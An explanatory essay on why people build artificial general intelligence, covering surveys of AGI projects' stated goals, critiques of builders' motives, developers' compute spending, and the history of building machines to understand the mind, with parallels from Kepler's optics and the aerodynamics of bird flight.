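# Reasons for building artificial general intelligence: understanding the mind, improving policy and solving global problems

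## Who gives which reasons for building AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A narrow system does one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing besides play chess, and a program that predicts protein structures cannot draft a contract. Superintelligence would be an AI system far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last months or less, too short for institutions to adjust, while a slow takeoff would last years or decades, with intermediate systems in use before superintelligence.

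Whether AGI already exists became a subject of active dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, holds that even a score at or near the maximum does not prove AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports two other assessments of the same evidence, each based on different criteria. The consultancy Forrester calls Astra an early form of AGI, while the AGI Society, a scholarly association, thinks the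 published evidence does not yet show that it is AGI.

People who set out to build AGI have given three main public-spirited reasons. The first is scientific, that a working artificial mind would show how human thought works. The second is political, that AGI could help governments choose and carry out better policies. The third is the hope that machines' added thinking capacity could help with problems people have failed to solve alone, such as disease, poverty and climate change.

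### Two counts of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project and record what each one was for. Baum found 45. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey, they were in 30 countries, and he found them through eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, web searches and his own knowledge. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added three sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and tips from readers of the first survey. It identified 72 active projects in 37 countries.

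The survey counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown visible activity in the previous three years, such as a publication or an updated website. The project also had to describe its work as AGI, or do research towards something that others regard as AGI. The survey left out deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) unless a team explicitly said it wanted to build AGI, because there was so much deep learning work that it would have crowded out everything else.

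They then coded the projects, which means sorting text into categories that can be counted. "Humanitarian" covered statements about benefiting humanity as a whole, including using AGI against poverty and disease. "Intellectualist" covered building AGI as an intellectual achievement or using it to pursue intellectual questions. "Transhumanist" covered benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI itself, and "ecocentric" covered benefiting ecosystems. One project could have several goals. Only explicit statements by a project's own team counted, so a company that sold software but never mentioned money was not coded as seeking profit.

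The table gives the counts that Fitzgerald and colleagues report, all under the coding rules of 2020.

| Stated goal | The 45 projects Baum found in 2017 | The 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017 | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | 3 | 4 | 3 |
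| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Most of the apparent shift from seeking knowledge to helping humanity over the three years between the first and last columns comes from projects that the first survey missed. The middle column shows that humanitarian projects already outnumbered intellectualist ones in 2017. Baum had missed many of them because they were small private companies that his sources did not cover. Of the 39 projects that the second survey added, 29 were private companies. The real change between the two dates was five more humanitarian projects and two fewer intellectualist ones.

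The more durable finding is that stated goals differ by type of institution. In 2020, 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals, and 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian ones. Each group tended to give the reason that its host institution could most easily defend, which is a hint that stated reasons may depend partly on their audience.

These categories fit the three purposes only loosely. "Intellectualist" covers anyone who finds AGI a fascinating engineering problem, whether or not they care about the human mind. Better public policy had no category of its own, and a project with that aim would presumably have been classed as humanitarian. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that classifying goals took more interpretation than the rest of their data. For example, they classed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as humanitarian partly because it named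 climate change among humanity's great challenges, though the same statement could have supported classing it as ecocentric. Each project also counts once, regardless of size. Thirty of the 72 had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, while the four large ones (DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project) included teams of more than a hundred.

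Projects' stated goals were associated with some differences in how they approached safety, or at least in what they said about it. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 showed some engagement with AGI safety, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectualist goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected something like this because they thought a researcher who wants AGI for its own sake has less reason to think about its effects. A less flattering explanation is that companies that publish statements about humanity also publish them about safety.

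By late 2026, a handful of companies dominate the field, and the models now in dispute came from deep learning, most of which the survey set aside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five of the largest developers, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, some 17 times its capacity two years before. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, and OpenAI's lead over DeepMind may not be real. Anthropic and SpaceXAI are not on the 2020 list. The number of academic projects had already fallen from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, mostly because their leaders moved on or retired.

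### Stated purpose and operating motive

Both surveys measured stated purposes (the reasons builders give in public) rather than operating motives (the incentives that direct the work), and the researchers knew this. Only 3 of the 72 projects in 2020 named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit corporations, and Fitzgerald and colleagues think the true number is probably higher. Some companies marketed AGI as a product or a business solution without calling profit their aim. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 39 further projects that used words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" in their profiles but showed little or no work on either, and they suggest that the label had become a valuable brand.

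Nine projects had military connections, mostly research funding, and eight of those nine stated the advancement of knowledge as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the researchers and their universities, not the militaries, set the goals. That seems right, but it also means that we can learn little from a researcher's stated purpose, even a sincere one, about why someone funds the work.

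In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who would rather see companies build narrower tools, describes how the motives for developing AI have changed. Until around 2020, he writes, AI was largely an academic problem, and curiosity drove it. Researchers who had to justify developing it would list, somewhat vaguely, new medicines, new materials and better processes. Then AI became an engineering and product business under some of the world's largest companies, and researchers lost control of its direction. The companies openly cite productivity for society and profit for themselves. Aguirre thinks they avoid discussing another motive, which is that AGI, unlike lesser AI, can replace workers one for one. Labour makes up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and an employer who would never pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool would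 pay that much to replace a salary.

Aguirre's main evidence is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition suits a seller of labour, but OpenAI adopted it in 2018, while it was still a nonprofit and in what Aguirre regards as the idealistic period. Either the commercial aim is older than his history allows, or the drafters chose paid work as a yardstick because it can be measured. His dates also don't fit well with the surveys, in which companies outnumbered universities by 2017. The shift he describes is much clearer in money and chips than in the number of projects.

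He says governments speak of economic and scientific leadership, while their military and intelligence leaders privately want a strategic advantage over rivals. The claim about private motives is an inference, since outsiders do not attend these leaders' meetings. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign in 2020 that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they noted that they would have missed a secret programme.

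Unlike Aguirre, who takes AGI seriously as a technology, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term refers to no particular imminent technology and that its vagueness is useful. In their view, the promise of abundance attracts private capital and public spending, and the vague term lets the people who receive the money avoid accountability for what they do with it. They point out that people define AGI to suit their own business arrangements. In a leaked agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit as the test for AGI.

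Hanna and Bender argue that such promises do harm by diverting attention and money from existing problems and services. If AGI will solve climate change, as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt has suggested, nobody needs to worry about the emissions of data centres now. If autonomous AI scientists will end all disease within a decade, ordinary research and public services look like a poor use of funds. They connect the same promises to Stargate, the AI infrastructure venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at a press conference with President Trump in January 2025, and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed when they wrote. They advise people to ask, when someone talks up AGI, which social or political problem that person wants to paper over.

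Hanna and Bender's claim that the term AGI doesn't refer to anything imminent is harder to maintain after September 2026 than it was in June 2025, when they described chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Their points about the term's vagueness and its promoters' interests have held up better. Executives, consultants and test designers still mean different things by AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded to Astra by announcing that "AGI has arrived" and added that 400,000 of the chips his company sells were coming online next, as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports. None of this settles whether a system that deserved the name would help to cure diseases. Hanna and Bender describe how the promise of AGI benefits those who make it, but the promise could still come true.

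Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that belief drives the pursuit of AGI more than money does. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they trace it to a family of overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these ideologies share the hope that superior intelligence will bring about a utopia, and they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Some builders have documented links to such ideas. Ben Goertzel, who led two of the projects in the 2020 survey, has called himself a cosmist in print and holds that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, with people free to decide whether to join the new world. The surveys give less support to the thesis as a description of the field in general. Only 5 of 72 projects stated transhumanist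 goals, although projects would be unlikely to state unpopular beliefs openly.

Builders answer the charge about money by saying that revenue is a means to their purpose. They argue that AGI research costs billions, which a company can raise only by earning money from customers and attracting investors. Fitzgerald and colleagues allow for this possibility, and they found three companies (GoodAI, Vicarious and the makers of a system named WILLIAM) that explicitly rejected profit as a goal. The builders' argument would be stronger if they had made binding commitments to treat revenue as a means, and some have tried to do so.

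OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, saying it needed far more capital than donors would give. In 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation without the cap. Both changes moved it closer to an ordinary company, as one would expect if profit had become its motive in practice or if its purpose had turned out to be very expensive.

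Anthropic, a rival developer, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance, in no set order of priority, the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its public purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders in general. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

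A prospectus is better evidence of a company's motives than a mission page, because the company is legally liable for false statements in it. But a prospectus is written for investors, who want to hear about winning, much as the public wants to hear about cures. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

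### Where the computing power goes

Computing power is the largest expense of these companies, and how they use it is harder to embellish than a charter. They use it mainly to serve users, which earns money now, and for research and development (R&D), which produces later models. Epoch AI based its main estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on figures that the company had shared with investors and that journalists had obtained. It put spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research amount is an accounting figure spread over several years, which Epoch AI takes to mean that OpenAI actually spent about $2 billion in 2024, bringing R&D to about $5 billion. The figures include projections for the last quarter and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025, according to reported figures, OpenAI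 split its computing power about equally between the two uses.

Epoch AI compiled a similar breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 and for two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts because of their share offerings. It calls the Anthropic part somewhat speculative. The figures for the first half of 2026 are more reliable because they come from the registration statement, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, although the outlet had to estimate how much went to free users.

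| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving users | R&D share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | at least 66% |
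| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | about 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | about 95% |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released, a tenth of its spending on R&D computing in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

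Anthropic in 2026 is the most informative case, because the company told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, yet it devoted two thirds of its computing power to research, training and internal use. A firm that cared chiefly about this year's income would have served more of the customers it was turning away, so the aim of maximizing immediate profit does not explain Anthropic's choice.

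This spending is consistent with all the other motives. A company would spend this way if it expected far larger profits from a later model, wanted to be first, or sincerely hoped to end disease and believed that only a more capable system could do it. A breakdown of how much computing goes to medicine, poverty or the study of the mind, and how much to making the next model better at paid work, would tell these motives apart, but none of these figures includes one. In 2017, Baum worried that companies would be harder to regulate if AGI research came to pay for itself in the short term. The 2020 survey found only hints of that, but Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 is much stronger evidence.

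But doubts about the builders don't settle whether their reasons are good. Suppose a shipping company pays for better weather forecasts only to save fuel, but tells the public that the forecasts will save fishermen's lives. Whether they do depends on the forecasts, the fishermen and whether anyone sends them the warnings, not on the company's motive. Similarly, whether building a mind would explain the mind doesn't depend on whether the claim comes from a curious professor or a company about to sell shares, and a sincere builder can be wrong about what cures diseases. Motive does matter when judging how far to trust a builder's word on things outsiders cannot check, and whether a builder who had AGI would use it for the purpose that justified building it.

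## The case for building a mind in order to understand the mind

The scientific reason for building AGI, to understand the mind, is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, explained it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. No recording survives, according to the mathematics website The Aperiodical, so the wording comes from his script.

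Turing spent most of *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) arguing that a computer could in principle behave like a brain. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that this argument assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on the grounds of quantum mechanics. The computer also has to be large enough, probably at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. The more basic difficulty was that nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to write.

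Turing gave his scientific reason only in the last sentence of the talk, where he said that the process of thinking is still rather mysterious but that he expected the attempt to build a thinking machine to help greatly in "finding out how we think ourselves". He didn't argue for this. He expected the attempt itself to help, so even a failed project might teach something. But an earlier passage of the talk gives a reason for doubt. Turing said that a programmer doesn't need to understand how instructions lead to the machine's behaviour, any more than someone who plants a seed needs to understand germination. He also expected that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching. If so, its makers could teach a machine to think without understanding thinking any better themselves.

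The psychologist Kenneth Craik had already given a better reason to expect that building a mind would explain it. During the Second World War he studied how people use cockpits and military control panels (Science Museum Group, *Craik, Kenneth James William*) and wrote a short book on thought, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). The book divides thinking into three steps. A person translates something in the world into symbols such as words or numbers, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates those back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to a design.

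Some machines already modelled physical processes. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum followed the height of the tide. Craik called a physical system a model of a process if it works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time. He hypothesized that the brain contains such models. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out actions there and choose the best one before danger arrives.

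Craik also proposed testing theories of this kind by treating the claim that the mind is a mechanism as a hypothesis and following it until it was clear exactly where it broke down. Earlier writers had simply asserted the claim. Every working model breaks down somewhere, because it is only an analogy, and the builder can learn what the theory lacks by seeing where the model fails. That would explain how even a failed attempt could help, which Turing did not do.

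The tide predictor also shows how little a working model can explain. It gives the right heights without simulating the moon's gravity or the movement of water. Someone who took it apart would learn the useful fact that a tide is a sum of regular oscillations, but nothing about what causes them.

### The General Problem Solver and a student thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were among the first to compare a running program with a person's thinking step by step. From the autumn of 1955, Newell used computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the human mind, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes a committee the council set up in October 1957 to study the simulation of human thinking, and a 1958 summer institute that trained researchers in it.

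The Logic Theorist, one of Newell and Simon's early programs, proved theorems in symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that such a program took the mystery out of problem solving by showing how sequences of simple processes could solve complex problems, which people had not understood. They concluded that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver. They could not yet say in detail whether people worked the same way, because the psychological experiments they had at hand used somewhat different problems.

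Their next program, the General Problem Solver, let them make the comparison. In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) gave a student a string of logical symbols, a second string to turn it into, and twelve rules for rewriting such strings. As he worked, the student said which rule he wanted to use and why, and the experimenters recorded what he said. The program worked on the same problem and printed a trace of the goals it set and the rules it tried. Newell and Simon then compared the transcript with the trace.

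The program used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the current string with the target string and picked out a difference, such as an extra letter or a wrong connective. Then it looked up which rules reduce that kind of difference and tried one. If the rule didn't fit the string, the program set a new goal of making it fit and approached that goal in the same way. Parts of the transcript follow this pattern closely. The student considered a rule that would delete half of the string, dropped it because he would lose a letter he needed, and then looked for a way to get rid of the "if–then" symbols. The program considered and dropped rules in much the same order.

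However, the student changed both halves of the string at once, while the program dealt with one at a time. A little later he remarked that he should have changed only the left half, and the program had no mechanism for reviewing a choice like that.

This did test whether a person used the program's method, but only on one kind of puzzle, and Newell and Simon judged the fit by reading the two records side by side. They had also drawn the program's methods partly from transcripts of this kind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Someone also has to decide which mental step a spoken remark stands for. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate this with another program, which turned a person's remarks into a description of what the person knew at each stage.

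### Four premises, and the gap between "enough" and "what people use"

The General Problem Solver is a clear example of understanding by building, the method of testing a theory of the mind by making a machine that works as the theory says. The case for the method has four premises:

1. A theory of thinking must be explicit enough to run as a program.
2. Running the program exposes gaps that a theory in words can hide.
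3. A program that succeeds shows which mechanisms are enough for the task.
4. Comparing the program with people shows which of those mechanisms people use.

Much of the evidence that running a theory exposes its gaps comes from machines that performed poorly. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland gives an example from vision in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a volume in which five scientists argued over the value of AI research. He writes that nobody had realized how messy most visual input is, or how much processing it takes to make sense of it, until researchers tried to make machines interpret images of the real three-dimensional world. People do this processing without noticing, so a theory in words could easily leave it out.

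Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, claims in the same volume that the defects of a theory written as a program become apparent as soon as it runs. That seems too optimistic, because a program can fail because the computer is too small, or succeed because the programmer has filled a gap in the theory with his own knowledge. For example, James Lighthill, the mathematician who wrote the main report, thought the modest success of chess programs came mainly from the human skill that had gone into their formula for judging a position.

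A larger problem is that a machine can do a task well without helping to explain how people do it. By 1972 Smith's Aviation had an automatic system that landed large aircraft more reliably than pilots did, and the British authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. As Sutherland points out, a system that guides a plane down a beam needs none of a pilot's intelligence. We therefore learn almost nothing from its mechanism about how a pilot lands.

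People usually describe this gap using the work of David Marr, a British neuroscientist whom Lighthill had consulted. Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels for explaining anything that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and which steps it takes. The implementational level is the physical hardware. A cash register and a schoolchild who add up the same bill match at the computational level, but the register may work in binary rather than decimal, and it runs on circuits rather than neurons.

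A program that solves a problem therefore shows only that its algorithm can do that computation, and a person may do the same computation by other steps. Turing had no interest in matching the brain's hardware, and remarked on another occasion that it doesn't matter that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge". But how people think is largely a question about the algorithm, so answering it requires comparing the program with people, as Newell and Simon tried to do with their student.

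Sutherland added that such a comparison should include human limits and mistakes, since people can hold only about seven chunks of information in short-term memory and often behave irrationally. A program meant to model people has to reproduce these traits, while one meant only to be intelligent has no reason to. By this standard, a machine can become a worse model of human thought as it gets better at thinking. Sutherland still expected to learn from programs that work differently from people, if only by contrast, much as formal logic has sharpened our understanding of "and" and "not" in everyday speech.

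### Lighthill's verdict and McCarthy's reply

The scientific purpose faced its first official test in Britain. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and wanted an opinion from outside the field, so Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and questioning researchers. He sorted the work by motive into three categories. Advanced automation aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes. The computer study of the central nervous system used models to explain findings in neurobiology and psychology. Between them he placed a bridging category, "building robots", which covered machines and programs that mimicked human abilities, usually in a tiny artificial world such as a chessboard or a table of toy blocks. Lighthill thought this work could be justified only by what it contributed to the other two categories, and he judged that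 it had failed.

He gave the combinatorial explosion as a general cause. A program with ten options at each of ten steps faces ten billion paths, and a wider range of knowledge multiplies the options. Programs coped only where people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular subject. He found the record "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs" that tried to mimic human problem solving.

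Lighthill did not reject the scientific purpose. He accepted that computer models had helped psychologists to separate theories that might be true from theories that could not be made to work. He added that some of the most remarkable discoveries about the brain, including many about the visual cortex, had needed no computer model. He wanted modellers to master the experimental facts and work closely with psychologists and neurobiologists. People who don't doubt that AGI is possible can still hold that view today, and it is a serious alternative to building AGI in order to understand the mind. In the 1970s, his verdict on the bridging category had more effect, and Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

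John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific work. He held that researchers can study intelligence apart from both its applications and its form in animals or humans. Every thinker faces much the same conditions. Objects persist and move, actions have effects that the thinker only partly knows, and the thinker has to pick out the relevant facts from everything it has experienced. Methods of solving problems therefore depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer.

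If McCarthy is right, a method that works is closer to the method people use than it looks. The later history of chess only partly supports him. He expected master-level play to require programs that recognize patterns and "chess ideas", not just better search. Deep Blue surpassed that level mainly by searching around 200 million positions a second, which no person could do. People and programs both had to look ahead, but they could choose which positions to examine in very different ways.

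McCarthy's remarks about aircraft suggest a better argument for building a general machine. The automatic landing system did not need intelligence because it had radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and watch for cows and potholes would need AI techniques. Each added demand rules out some shortcuts, so there should be fewer ways to build a machine that does everything people do than one that only lands planes. This is probably the best reason to think that AGI would teach us more about human thought than a collection of narrow systems would. Nobody knows how many ways would remain, although the histories of flight and optics offer some guidance.

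McCarthy also conceded that AI had given neurophysiology little, and that most of that was negative. It had shown that some proposed mechanisms, such as those in Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*, were too vague or too weak to produce the behaviour they were supposed to explain. He thought psychology had gained more. Behaviourists allowed only connections between things an observer can see, but AI had encouraged psychologists to credit people and animals with complex internal data structures, because models with them could do things that behaviourist models could not.

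He harshly criticized some of his colleagues, complaining that many papers reported that a computer had done something new without giving a coherent account of how the program worked. Such papers do nothing for the scientific purpose, however impressive the feat. He also listed the General Problem Solver among the general schemes whose inventors had promised too much, though he thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually.

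### Who holds the view now

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known holder of the view today. He studied memory and imagination for his doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and three colleagues add a comparison with the human brain to Turing's idea. They suggest that turning intelligence into an algorithm and making this comparison might throw light on creativity, dreams and perhaps one day consciousness.

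In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues want AI to supply the study of the mind with concepts, models and proofs, but they reject building human-level AI as a practical goal. They still want explicit theories, and their position is closer to Lighthill's than to McCarthy's.

Hassabis's version also has a difficulty that Newell and Simon did not face. They wrote the General Problem Solver's methods themselves, so the program was already a theory before it ran. Engineers who train a neural network write the learning procedure but not what the network learns, which is close to the teaching that Turing had in mind. If such a network matched people at every cognitive task, that would show that its design, training procedure and data are enough to produce that ability. But researchers would still have to discover what steps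 the network takes before they could compare them with people's.

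## What optics did for the eye and aerodynamics for bird flight

Two older cases show how a machine can help explain how an animal works. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained how the eye forms an image by treating it as an optical instrument. In the twentieth century, zoologists used theory that engineers had developed for aircraft to explain how birds stay in the air. AI researchers have cited flight for decades, mostly in arguments about how best to build a thinking machine, but both cases also bear on whether building one would explain human thought.

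### Kepler and the picture on the retina

Kepler came to study the eye through his work on eclipses. His book *Ad Vitellionem Paralipomena* is mainly about measuring how much of the Sun or Moon an eclipse covers, and the eye is the only optical instrument in it, according to IMSS's *Johann Kepler, Ad Vitellionem paralipomena ..., Frankfurt, 1604*.

Astronomers watched solar eclipses in a camera obscura, a dark room where light passing through a small hole in one wall casts an upside-down picture on the opposite wall. The Moon looked smaller in these pictures than it should, and Kepler worked out that the hole caused this. Each point of the Sun casts a spot of light as wide as the hole, so the bright crescent spreads at its edges and covers part of the Moon's dark disc.

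The pupil is also a fairly wide hole, so if nothing bent the incoming light, each point of a scene would cast a wide spot on the back of the eye and the picture would be a blur. Kepler had seen a lens project pictures in a darkened room in Dresden, and he used a water-filled glass globe as a model of the eye. Carlos Alberto Cardona reconstructs Kepler's theorem that a narrow beam spreading from one point and passing through a transparent sphere comes together again at one point on the other side. Kepler reached this result using an inaccurate law of refraction, the rule for how far light bends when it enters glass or water. He took the layout of the eye from the anatomist Felix Platter, as *Os fundamentos da óptica geométrica de Johannes Kepler* describes, and concluded that the eye focuses an inverted picture on the retina.

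Earlier theorists, including Leonardo da Vinci, had rejected an inverted picture because they assumed that nobody could see the world upright through one. According to Hektoen International (2019), Kepler succeeded because he followed the light to the retina and treated everything after that as a separate problem. In a passage translated by Rekveld in *Kepler on the camera eye*, Kepler describes several ways the picture might reach the soul, then leaves all this "to the Physicists to discuss".

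People had worn spectacles since the late thirteenth century, but for three hundred years nobody could correctly explain why they helped. Kepler explained that a long-sighted eye would focus light behind the retina, a short-sighted eye focuses it in front, and the right lens moves the focus onto the retina. His theory also predicted that the image on the retina is upside down. In 1637 René Descartes described how to check this by cutting away the back of a dead ox's eye, covering the gap with something thin and white, and looking for the image there.

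Kepler's optics explained nothing beyond the retina. According to Mrowka, Descartes thought that the mind interprets the retinal image at the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain. This did not explain how the mind interprets it. A full account of sight has to explain how cells in the retina and brain pick out edges, movement and faces, and no part of Kepler's camera obscura did this. Scientists later learned much of how it works by recording from cells in animals' brains, which fits Lighthill's remark that many discoveries about the visual cortex had needed no computer model.

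Before Kepler, nearly all theorists thought of optical images as subjective, according to *Ptolemy, Alhazen, and Kepler and the Problem of Optical Images*. Kepler treated them as real pictures that fall on a screen, and so solved his problem by leaving the mind out of it. That makes the eye an awkward precedent for people who want to build a mind in order to understand minds, because they are trying to explain the part he left out.

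### From birds to aircraft and back

Inventors learned from birds first. George Cayley, an English baronet who began designing fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, compared the weight of a rook with the area of its wings, and he knew that birds can glide with their wings held still. He saw that flapping both holds a bird up and drives it forward, and that a machine could use separate parts for each. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied storks and measured the lift on curved plates shaped like sections of a wing. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. He then made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

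Wilbur and Orville Wright started from Lilienthal's figures. In 1900 Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to right themselves after a gust by twisting their wingtips. The brothers' 1902 glider and 1903 Flyer banked by twisting their wings, and AOPA's *Flying like the birds* compares this with films of birds turning. But in a 1941 letter Orville denied that he and Wilbur had first learned anything from birds. He wrote that they had worked out the principles, then checked whether birds used them. He compared learning about flight from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because the trick is much easier to spot once you know what to look for. Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, though it doesn't prove that he watched the buzzards before he had the idea.

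Inventors who copied birds more closely built many ornithopters, machines that fly by flapping, but Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* finds that the old ones didn't work and the newer ones don't seem to either. The Wrights' 1901 glider had curved wings, as Lilienthal recommended, yet it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel, tested some two hundred wing shapes, and concluded that a constant engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high, an error they could not have found by watching birds.

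The modern form of the equation they were using is

L = ½ρv²SC

L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, v the airspeed and S the area of the wings. C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and which engineers usually measure. In level flight the lift equals the weight mg, where m is the mass and g the acceleration of gravity, so v = √(2mg/ρSC). For a 1 kg gull with 0.2 m² of wing, this gives √(19.6/0.144), or about 12 m/s. The table compares the gull with a Boeing 747 partway through a long flight, using typical figures.

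| | Gull | Boeing 747 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 1 kg | 310,000 kg |
| Wing area | 0.2 m² | 525 m² |
| Air density | 1.2 kg/m³ | 0.38 kg/m³ |
| Lift coefficient | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Speed from the equation | about 12 m/s | about 260 m/s |
| Usual measured speed | roughly 10–14 m/s | about 250 m/s |

The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because C can vary and these values are typical for cruising. But the speed depends only on the square root of C, so even doubling C would lower the speed by less than 30%. The equation also rules out level flight at 5 m/s, because the gull would need a C of about 3.3, well beyond what a bird's wing can produce in a steady glide.

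Colin Pennycuick, a British zoologist and pilot, brought this theory back to birds in the 1960s. He trained a pigeon to glide in a wind tunnel that he could tilt, so that the bird stayed in place while gliding downhill against the air. For flapping flight, he adapted the theory of helicopters. The power a bird needs to hold itself up falls as it flies faster, but the power it needs to push its body through the air rises steeply. The total is lowest at one speed, and the bird goes furthest on its fat reserves at a higher one. Field workers could then compare these speeds with the ones migrating birds choose.

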